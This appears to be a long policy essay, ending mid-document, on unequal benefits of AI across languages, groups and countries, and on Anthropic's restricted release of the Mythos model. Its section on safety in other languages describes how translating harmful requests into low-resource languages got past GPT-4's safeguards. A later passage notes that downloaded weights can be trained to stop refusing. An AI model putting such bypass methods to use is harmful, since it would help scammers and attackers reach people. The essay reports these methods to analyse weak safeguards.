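*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible reply to a question, and Elle turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the replies of 60 groups of people. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. The correlation between their rankings of the groups averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order, and reached 0.91 for income groups. Prompting the models to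 favor a particular group's views didn't remove this bias.

The groups that the models matched best included Southerners with little formal education, and people earning under $30,000 a year also ranked well. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. Santurkar and colleagues created the survey questions for a well-known audit of language models in 2023, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work from that period as showing a shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Elle's reward models also date from 2023, so neither result is much evidence about the models people use now. Together they suggest that human feedback can consistently favor some groups, but not that it always favors the rich.

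Comparisons between countries give more consistent results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' answers with a survey of 30 European countries and found the closest match with richer, more educated people in more Western countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that models asked to imitate people from a given country do so more accurately for Australia, North America and Europe than for the Middle East. For most of the models it tested, accuracy rose with a country's income per person.

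Asking a model questions in people's own language doesn't reliably bring its answers closer to theirs. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions about values and compared their answers with those of survey respondents in 13 countries, including Argentina and Kenya. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the models' answers and the respondents' was between 0.31 and 0.37 when the questions were in English. Switching to the respondents' language increased the distance for three of the four models.

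Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country reduced the distance only from 0.343 to 0.336. Asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced the distance to 0.270, about a fifth lower. GPT-5.4 had therefore learned something about people in Kenya that it mostly didn't use when answering a Kenyan.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models estimated the differences between societies to be less than half their measured size. When the question named no society, the models' estimates were closest to those they gave for the United States. The survey data came from volunteers rather than representative samples, so the true differences are uncertain.

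It isn't obvious that a model should match local opinion. In a country where most people think women shouldn't work, a model that adopted the majority view would be worse for many women. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on when a closer match is better. A model can also match people's survey answers without treating them well. A lender's model could match all the farmer's views on religion and family and still underestimate her ability to repay a loan.

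### Missing facts and missing languages

For many purposes, how accurately a model answers questions about people matters more than whether its opinions match theirs. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. Each question was asked about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. This separates two kinds of failure. A model might give a fact correctly in another language but not in Yorùbá, or it might be unable to give it in any language.

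| Language of the question | Correct about the US | Correct about Nigeria |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 50% | 20% |
| Yorùbá | 27% | 11% |

Most of the errors about Nigeria came from missing knowledge. Even in English, the best model answered only 29 percent of the questions about Nigeria correctly, while the three strongest models scored between 66 and 79 percent on Britain and the United States. Letting the models reply in English to questions in Nigerian languages changed the average score by less than 2 percentage points. Scores dropped more from English to Yorùbá on questions about the United States than on questions about Nigeria, because the models knew more about the United States to begin with.

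The results depend on the kind of fact. Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best model in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98 percent of questions about politics and 96 percent about culture, but only 26 percent about statistics. Many of the correct answers for Nigeria came from a single survey report, so a model that could look up that report might do far better. But an aid agency that relied on a model's memory for how many women give birth without a midwife could easily plan for the wrong number.

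Other tests find a larger effect of language. The World Bank reports that models' accuracy across several kinds of task is about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. It attributes the gap to the text that models learn from. About 43 percent of the web pages in a widely used collection are in English. Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria but much less digitized text than Catalan, Finnish or Swedish.

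Even speakers of well-documented languages get better results from AI models in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers 13 languages, including Chinese and French, and reports that every model tested did better in English on questions unrelated to local culture. Dialects can also reduce accuracy. In one test that the World Bank describes, replacing a single key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent.

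These differences affect whether people can get help from their own governments. The World Bank asked four frontier models about 20 public services, from taxes to public safety, in 166 countries. Countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on average, even after the World Bank adjusted for income and governments' readiness for digital services. The advantage is modest, since countries' scores spanned several points. A government's overall progress in putting its services online predicted its score well. The World Bank thinks the advantage for English may reflect the models' training data more than the quality of the services.

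Even in an English-speaking country with a high score, some people may get poor answers. Kenya's main public service website offers more than 22,000 services and opens in English, which *AI for eGovernance* (2026) notes is often people's third language, after their own and Swahili. Answers in English may also be inaccurate. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested models on more than 22,000 questions about British public services and raised concerns about whether people could trust the answers.

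### Safety in other languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of this training uses English. In 2023, researchers bypassed GPT-4's safeguards with 79 percent of their harmful requests by translating them into languages with little digital text. The same requests in English worked less than 1 percent of the time, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Companies have improved their safeguards since then, and one tool for detecting harmful content now covers 119 languages. But developers of such tools still rely heavily on machine translations of English examples, which can miss threats and insults that only local people would recognize.

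Newer research suggests the problem remains. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the pattern of internal activity that normally leads models to refuse a request. In most models, this signal was less than a tenth as strong for harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili as it was in English. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests without connecting it to their safety training. This internal measure doesn't show how often the models would give a harmful answer.

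Weak safeguards in some languages can also harm people who don't use AI. A swindler who can get a model to write convincing scam messages in Hausa can send them to people who have never heard of the model. English speakers are at risk too if someone can get instructions for an attack in Twi and translate them into English. Better safeguards in these languages would therefore protect people with no access to AI and people who use it only in English.

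### Written rules and models as judges

Written principles are the most direct way to protect people who give no feedback. Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution to weigh the interests of third parties, and a developer can have an AI model judge answers against rules like this instead of relying only on human raters. The interests of people who rated nothing could then affect which answers score well.

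There is little evidence on how well this works for people like her. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use people's preferences instead. Their paper, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, also points out that nobody had independently evaluated Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, although the European Parliament relied on the company's claims when it chose Claude for its archives.

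A model that judges answers by whether they harm third parties can apply that rule well only if it knows what would harm, for example, a sorghum farmer. The tests of Nigerian statistics show how patchy such knowledge can be. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human raters with models could close off other ways for people to contest the values that developers build in.

Researchers could test the principles by training two versions of a model, one with a rule about third parties and one without, and giving both requests that benefit the user at somebody else's expense. The victim would be a shopkeeper in Paris in some requests and a farmer in Burkina Faso in others. If the rule protected both victims equally well, written principles could make up for much of what ratings leave out. If it protected only the shopkeeper, developers would also have to improve what the model knows about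 such farmers.

### More data and wider consultation

Broad training data already represents absent people to some extent, because other people write about them. This seems to work fairly well for the politics and culture of African countries. It works badly for official statistics, and adding more text in a language may not help. N-ATLaS, a small model adapted for Nigeria, was trained on about 200,000 examples each in Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá, but it still answered only 6 percent of questions about official statistics correctly in Igbo and 12 percent in Hausa.

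Governments could supply some of the missing facts. The World Bank recommends that they publish official information as ordinary web pages rather than scanned images, and notes that governments may be the only organizations with both a mandate and a reason to produce good collections of text in local languages. AI has made this work cheaper. In one study, digitizing large tables with AI cost a fiftieth as much as paying people to do it.

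Consultation could reveal preferences that ratings miss. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries about the kinds of answers they wanted from AI. All 21 models it tested gave answers that matched the preferences of the same 41 percent of people. A rater who chooses between two such answers can't choose a kind of answer that neither model gave. People also disagreed widely within each country, so recruiting a few raters from every country wouldn't capture the range of preferences.

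A survey shows what people want, but there is very little evidence on whether developers act on the results or whether the resulting models treat outsiders better. Surveys can also leave out non-users, as Anthropic's survey of Claude users did.

Developers may be tempted to save money by having a model answer for people they can't reach. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested 14 models that answered surveys on behalf of real people, using details such as age, education and ethnicity. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in their attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. For example, a model answering for a farmer might correctly report that she has no electricity but be wrong about whether she would want a loan.

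## Who was protected when a frontier model was withheld from the public

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws that attackers could use to break into computers. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix the flaws in their own software first.

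People disagree about whether withholding the model protected those without access to it. Some expect the benefits to spread widely, because a customer of a small bank in Lagos relies on much of the same software as a customer of a large one in New York. Others reply that the organisations with access secure the software they make and use, which does little for people who depend on other software. Holding back a dangerous model can protect people who can't use it if the benefits spread, which would strengthen the case for putting safety before access. Otherwise, the choice of who gets the model largely determines whom it protects.

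### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners for the program of the same name, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to defend their own software and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

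On the day of the launch, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, but that other companies would soon have equally capable models and one of them might release its model without safeguards. Anthropic wanted to give the defenders of the most important software a head start.

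On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on the software of any of these members could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

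With only a few hundred places, this is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, but it favors organisations with huge numbers of users. Burkina Faso has about 24 million people, so an attack that shut down every bank and phone company in the country would affect far fewer than 100 million. Anthropic was describing most of the new members, not setting a minimum, but by this measure a company whose failure would cripple a small country has a weaker claim to a place than a maker of widely used office software.

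### Whether to hold the model back

If a defender and an attacker find the same flaw on the same day, the attacker has the advantage because he can use it at once, while the defender has to write a fix, test it and wait for people to install it. So a head start of a few months for defenders can matter even if both sides end up with the same model.

Some security experts doubted that Anthropic's Mythos could do much that public models couldn't. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* describes a test in which the security firm Aisle tried small, cheap models with public weights on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and the models "recovered much of the same analysis". If attackers could already match Mythos with free models, restricting it mostly hurt defenders. But Aisle used flaws that Anthropic had already found, and analysing a known flaw is easier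 than discovering a new one.

Independent tests suggest that the gap was real. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites US government results on how well models could turn flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57, compared with 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models. The gap was probably short-lived. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on security tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

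In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model. A small bank could now buy Fable 5 to write its letters, but it got the weaker model's help when checking its own software for security flaws.

Another objection is that a private company decided who got access. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) calls for an end to "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on advanced AI. The republican argument about domination supports this objection, since people outside Glasswing depended on the company's decision and could not contest it. But releasing Mythos to everyone in April would also have given it to attackers, and the people running the oldest and least protected software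 would have been most at risk. The objection is more convincing against how Anthropic chose Glasswing's members than against the restriction itself.

Anthropic agrees that the program was too small. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. In the meantime, business customers that could pay had a partial substitute, an Anthropic product that uses the company's public models to search their code for flaws. Customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

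### How a fix reaches people without the model

Suppose an engineer at Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows. Microsoft writes a fix and sends it to every computer that receives its updates, including those in Ouagadougou. If the farmer's lender keeps her loan records on one of those computers, the records are safer, even if nobody at the lender has heard of Mythos. The farmer's gain takes nothing from anyone else, whereas a better bargaining agent for the trader might cost her money.

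Fixing open-source code can protect more people, because many products contain the same code. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, that could have helped criminals pass off a fake website as a bank's. The flaw now has a fix, which can protect people who have never heard of wolfSSL.

This only works if somebody examines the software, somebody fixes it and the user installs the fix. If a two-person company in Ouagadougou wrote the lender's loan program, probably nobody with access to Mythos has examined it, though somebody may have checked any open-source parts it contains. Some phones are too old to receive updates, and some software no longer has a maintainer.

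Chinese products are another gap in protection. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, so Huawei couldn't join Glasswing. Because Huawei has built many of Africa's mobile networks, a restriction aimed at China can also leave African phone users less protected.

Fixing flaws also takes much more human work than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a flaw, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

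Large companies seem to have coped better. Mosk found that Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported through one large program. Organisations that distribute Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day. However, these figures leave out flaws that were still secret. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional published flaws a month.

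Publishing a fix can even make some people less safe. Suppose 1,000 phones share a flaw that no attacker knows about. The maker announces a fix, and 800 phones install it. The other 200 are too old to install it, and attackers can now learn about the flaw from the announcement. Earlier research that Mosk cites found that attacks using a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. An attacker might have found the flaw anyway, but the owners of the old phones may have been safer before the announcement. People with little money are more likely to own such phones.

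### What the firms with access disclosed

When companies fix a flaw, they usually publish it in an international register. Mosk used this register to compare 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Chinese firms make a useful comparison because none could join at any point and many make similar products, such as phones and routers. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms shows the effect of having Mythos.

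Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month. Afterwards, disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more a month. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. When Mosk repeated the comparison as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the difference disappeared, so the Glasswing firms weren't simply pulling ahead every spring. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison didn't change the result, but they had only 10 flaws between them, so they add very little evidence.

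Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, which resemble them more closely. Some of the 26 may have joined in June, so this comparison ends in May.

| Change at Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to large firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
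| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |

The increase in disclosures is much smaller in the second comparison and only borderline significant. This may be partly because the comparison covers only two months after the launch, when many of the flaws Mythos had found were still secret. But the Chinese firms are also much smaller than the Glasswing firms and follow stricter national disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. Mythos probably led the Glasswing firms to disclose more flaws, but the evidence that it more than doubled the number is weaker.

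The record of who found the flaws adds to this doubt. Discoveries credited to the firms' own security teams rose eightfold, but from a low base, so they account for only about a third of the increase. Including flaws that a company published without crediting anyone raises the share to two fifths. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who hadn't received credit for any flaw in 2024. Most of them presumably couldn't use Mythos. They may have been using ordinary AI tools to search famous American products, which would raise the Glasswing firms' numbers even if Mythos had never existed.

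The program may also have helped users of other companies' software. Many large companies pay independent researchers to report flaws. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. They seem to have moved to software where they didn't have to compete with Mythos. The drop is small, about one flaw every two years for a typical researcher in this group, and part of it may have begun before the launch. Still, people could benefit this way even if nobody with Mythos ever examines the software they use.

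### Whether attackers did less harm

Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share can fall because firms disclose more flaws, without anyone becoming safer from the ones attackers exploit. For example, if attackers exploit 6 flaws, the share falls from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent when the number disclosed rises from 400 to 800.

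Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak here because, in the main period, attackers exploited only eight flaws in their products within three months, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. The first evidence of an attack also typically appeared 175 days after disclosure for exploited flaws in Chinese products, but on the day of disclosure for those in Glasswing firms' products.

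The steady number of exploited flaws is still mildly good news. The Glasswing firms published many more flaws, each of which gave attackers some information, and there is no sign that attackers used the additional ones. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit from finding flaws before attackers do might also take longer than six months to appear, because many of the flaws attackers were using had probably been discovered by them before the launch.

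For people without access, the main problem is that the study counts exploited flaws rather than victims. A flaw that attackers use against ten companies counts the same as one they use against a million phones. If people with new phones became safer and people with old ones less safe, the number of exploited flaws might not change.

Researchers could settle much of this by taking flaws that Glasswing firms had repaired and counting, in each country, how many machines still ran the old version after a month and how many of those attackers broke into. If machines in Burkina Faso got the fixes almost as quickly as machines in the United States, people without access would have received most of the protection. If the fixes reached Burkina Faso a year later or never, the program might have left the owners of machines there worse off.

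### Small lenders, India and middle powers

In July 2024, criminals attacked a technology company that served hundreds of small banks in rural India. Payments stopped at nearly 300 of them, and customers couldn't withdraw cash, although nobody reported losing money. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* uses the case to show how an attack on one supplier can affect many poor people. According to the guide, it is unclear how, or whether, Glasswing's protection will extend to microfinance lenders and mobile money companies.

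Few of those 300 banks could have made good use of Mythos themselves, but the case suggests that securing one supplier would have been an inexpensive way to protect them all. Anthropic's June expansion included many companies that supply software to other organisations, but Anthropic didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any serve small lenders in poor countries.

In the United States, big banks with access were passing information to smaller banks to help them prepare, according to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Some community bankers told ProSight, a financial industry association, that they would rely on industry groups and on big banks as "canaries in the coal mine". Independent Banker's *ICBA ensures community bank perspective is represented in AI security discussions* reports that the community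 bankers' trade association took their concerns to Glasswing members and recruited nearly 100 bankers from 39 states to work on AI. This kind of sharing depends on goodwill and contacts, and the farmer's lender is unlikely to have contacts at JPMorganChase.

Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Indian payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm were asking Anthropic for access within ten days of the launch. India's software industry association and technology ministry also held meetings to seek it. Fewer than ten Indian organisations got access in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. They came from government and business, but neither they nor Anthropic disclosed their names.

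The same article names 13 other countries in the expansion, all high-income, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries. India's success might mean that access went to countries with enough influence to ask for it. Anthropic's own measure might equally explain it, because an attack on a large Indian payment system could easily affect 100 million people.

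Richer countries without frontier developers were also uneasy. Britain's AI Security Institute had Mythos early enough to publish an evaluation in April, and Anthropic later offered the European Union access. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency joined Glasswing. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security. It prefers that middle powers share information about threats and negotiate with AI companies as a group. The other option it considers is siding with the United States or China in return for access, which might still fail them in a crisis.

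### When the US government cut off foreign access

On June 12, ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards that was meant for Glasswing members. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, while its other models remained available.

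The US government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence it had seen involved only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process.

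American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26, the government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use it again, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on Anthropic's models on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

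*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defenses and points out that the access can be revoked.

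## Proposals to guarantee everyone a minimum of AI

If unequal access to AI leaves some people worse off, one response is to guarantee everyone at least a minimum of access. The proposals range from a right to a personal AI agent to a mathematics tutor that children use by text message. They differ mainly in how much they would guarantee and who would pay for it.

### Universal basic agency

The most ambitious version is universal basic agency, under which every citizen would be entitled, as a matter of justice, to an AI agent of sufficient quality. Sharp and colleagues describe it as a promising idea for research rather than a finished policy. The argument uses John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things people have reason to want whatever their plans in life, such as basic liberties and income. A monk and a stockbroker want different things, but both may need to see a doctor or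 challenge a tax bill. If agents become the normal way to arrange such things, both have a use for one, and access to an agent starts to look like a primary good.

Most people can still see a doctor without an AI agent, just as people could manage without a bank account until employers stopped paying wages in cash. Sharp and colleagues therefore put most weight on universal availability where agents act as a gateway to services and opportunities.

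Under universal basic agency, rich people could still have better agents, or more of them, as long as everyone had one good enough to be useful. This is less demanding than Rawls's difference principle, which would allow the inequality only if it helped the people with the worst agents.

Governments could give people money instead of guaranteeing them AI. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare proposals for sharing the proceeds of advanced AI, including a universal basic income. A farmer who receives $50 can spend it on an AI agent or on seed, and she probably knows better than a ministry which she needs. *The Blind Spot in AI Distribution Debates* objects that people could keep their income and still lose the practical ability to start projects and solve problems without depending on a few dominant firms. However, if good agents are for sale, people can use the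 money to buy that ability too.

Cash helps less when nobody sells what people need. A good AI agent that works in Mooré would cost a lot to develop and little to copy, and no single farmer's $50 would persuade a company to build one. A government could pay for the development once and then let people decide whether to spend their own money on using the agent.

### How good the agent has to be

"Sufficient quality" could mean good enough for particular tasks. A government might list some, such as completing a benefits claim or identifying a crop disease from a photograph, and require the free agent to get each right 95% of the time. The standard could stay fixed while the best AI systems improved, and meeting it would get cheaper every year as prices fell.

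A fixed standard doesn't work for bargaining. Suppose agents were rated like chess players, where someone rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% on average. If the farmer's agent improves from 1,000 to 1,400 while the trader's improves from 1,200 to 1,600, the farmer's agent is much better than it was but still loses just as often. To keep her from falling behind, the government would have to buy her an agent close to the frontier every year.

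Standards might therefore be fixed for tasks that have no opponent and relative for tasks that do. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between free and premium agents on the same tasks, and testing what happens when stronger agents face weaker ones. They also propose using citizens' assemblies to find out which gaps people consider acceptable. The gap may matter less than it seems for everyday work, because the gains from paying more could taper off. For example, if a free agent fills in a form correctly, a premium agent can't do much better.

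A free AI agent would be at a disadvantage against a better one no matter who provided it, whether a government ministry or OpenAI.

### Public services and subsidised subscriptions

A government could run the AI service itself. Singapore's tax authority has an assistant that lets people check what they owe, change a payment plan and pay. The World Bank reports that the assistant saved taxpayers nearly 12,000 hours in 2024, or about seven seconds for each of Singapore's six million people. A national agent would have to do much more to provide basic agency.

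Public agents could handle work that no company finds profitable, such as telling poor families about benefits they haven't claimed. But Sharp and colleagues note that governments have a mixed record of providing digital services. A public agent also has a conflict of interest when the user's complaint is about the government. For example, if a ministry turned down a woman's claim, she would have to ask the ministry's own agent to challenge the decision.

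An autocrat could also spy on citizens through an agent that knows what each of them asks. The World Bank finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance technology after unrest at home. The farmer lives under a government that took power by force, so she might reasonably prefer a foreign company's agent to her own government's.

Subsidising private services would avoid some of these problems. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta to provide ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens. Thian reports in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* that people first take an online course in AI and then choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot. The choice should reduce dependence on one supplier, although Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. The offer also lasts only a year, and by the end many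 people may have organised their work around a product they have to start paying for.

Malta is small and rich, with good internet access. In Burkina Faso, giving ChatGPT Plus to all 24 million people at the list price of $20 a month would cost about $5.8 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's income. A government that poor would need a much cheaper service, and most of the country's people would first need a phone.

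### Models that anyone can run

A government can also download a model with public weights and run it on computers it controls, so nobody can later take the model away or raise its price. Governments can now choose from many such models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the top American models.

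Running a model for millions of people takes computers and engineers, which the poorest countries lack. India has tried to solve part of this problem by sharing computing power. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit*, a speaker described 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, available for less than $1 an hour. Smaller countries could pool their money, and the World Bank points to the African Union's joint financing of regional data centers. Shared computing mainly helps the start-ups and researchers who build services, so ordinary people benefit only if someone builds a service they can use.

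Public weights also make misuse harder to stop. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the copy. Publishing the weights of a model like Anthropic's Mythos would have given attackers permanent access to its capabilities.

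How serious this objection is depends on how capable the guaranteed AI is. Spreading a model that identifies crop diseases endangers almost nobody. But guaranteeing everyone an agent close to the frontier would also give them nearly the frontier's ability to break into computers, unless the safeguards hold. People who put alignment first could therefore support a fixed standard without much difficulty, but they have good reason to resist one that rises with the frontier, at least for models with public weights. Even modest models carry some risk, though, because they can write scam messages.

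### Small AI and the Rori tutor

In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill says developing countries don't need large models or big data centers to benefit from AI. He recommends small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions. "Small AI" can mean a small model that runs on a phone without an internet connection. It can also mean a service with one narrow purpose, which may use a large model in a distant data center as long as people can reach it by text or voice call.

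The World Bank describes several AI tools that have had good results. Nuru, which works offline on a phone, was better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves. In a randomized trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often. An Indian tool that analyzes coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people in tuberculosis screening, but this result is hard to judge without knowing how many healthy people it also flagged.

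Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning. It cost about $5 per student for at most 35 hours of tutoring, or around 14 cents an hour. Some of the gain may have come from practising mathematics for an hour a week rather than from the AI.

J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a plan for a larger trial, with 45 schools and about 8,100 students, that would randomly choose which classrooms get the tutor. The trial is meant to test whether different kinds of schools can use the tutor properly, and whether the gains hold when they do. It has no results yet.

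Rori isn't entirely small. Anthropic says that Rising Academies, which built Rori, uses Claude to interpret students' answers, alongside lesson plans that people wrote in advance. Students reach Rori through WhatsApp, so it depends on two American companies, Anthropic and Meta. But Claude seems fairly easy to replace, because Rising Academies has its own lesson plans and many models can recognise that "three quarters" and "0.75" are the same answer.

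A narrow tool can still fail when it is moved to a new place. The World Bank describes a tool that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. It rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' pictures because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. In Nigeria, another tool recommended more laboratory tests than doctors there would consider appropriate.

Most of the objections to spreading AI apply less to small AI. It costs little, is of little use to a thief, and is designed for places with poor connections. A child also benefits from learning fractions even if a richer child has a better tutor, though the gap matters if they compete for the same university place. But small AI provides a few particular benefits rather than agency in general. The farmer could have a good leaf scanner and health chatbot and still have nothing to help her appeal against the lender's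 refusal.

### Why the World Bank prefers interchangeable suppliers

Many governments want their own AI so that no one abroad can cut them off. The World Bank thinks this could become a trap for developing countries. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual GDP. A country that builds a data center still has to import the chips. AI also gets cheaper with scale, so countries that each build their own raise the cost for one another.

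The bank recommends using several suppliers for each part of the system and making sure one can replace another. It also recommends open models, regional computing and joint bargaining with other countries. This would leave some dependence, but governments would have more money for schools and clinics.

It offers two payment systems, India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and Brazil's Pix, as models for public AI. Before such systems, a payment app was most useful if the people you wanted to pay used the same one. With UPI, a customer of one bank can use any participating app to pay a customer of another. The operator sets common rules, and private companies compete to offer the best app. ThePrint describes such systems as shared building blocks that both public and private providers can use. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* counts 93 countries with instant payment systems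 run in the public interest.

An AI version for the farmer might start with a phone number she can call to ask, in Mooré, about her sorghum. A public system turns her speech into text, adds the local weather and soil data, and sends the question to one of three companies' models. The government owns the number, the data and a set of test questions with good answers. If one company doubles its price, engineers run the test questions on the other two and switch to whichever does better, while the farmer keeps calling the same number.

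Switching AI models would be harder than switching payment apps. A payment of 500 rupees is the same whichever app sends it, but two models can give different advice about the same plant. An agent that had spent a year learning how its user likes to work would be even harder to replace. The World Bank warns that mixing suppliers from different countries can also create technical problems and expose a country to conflicting regulations. People also may not use the choice they have. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled about four-fifths of UPI payments in 2025.

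The suppliers also need to be independent of each other. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its strongest models in June 2026, a country could have switched to another American company, but a broader order could have cut off access to both. Keeping a downloaded model ready on regional computers would protect a country better, even if the model was somewhat worse.

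### What a modest allowance would cost

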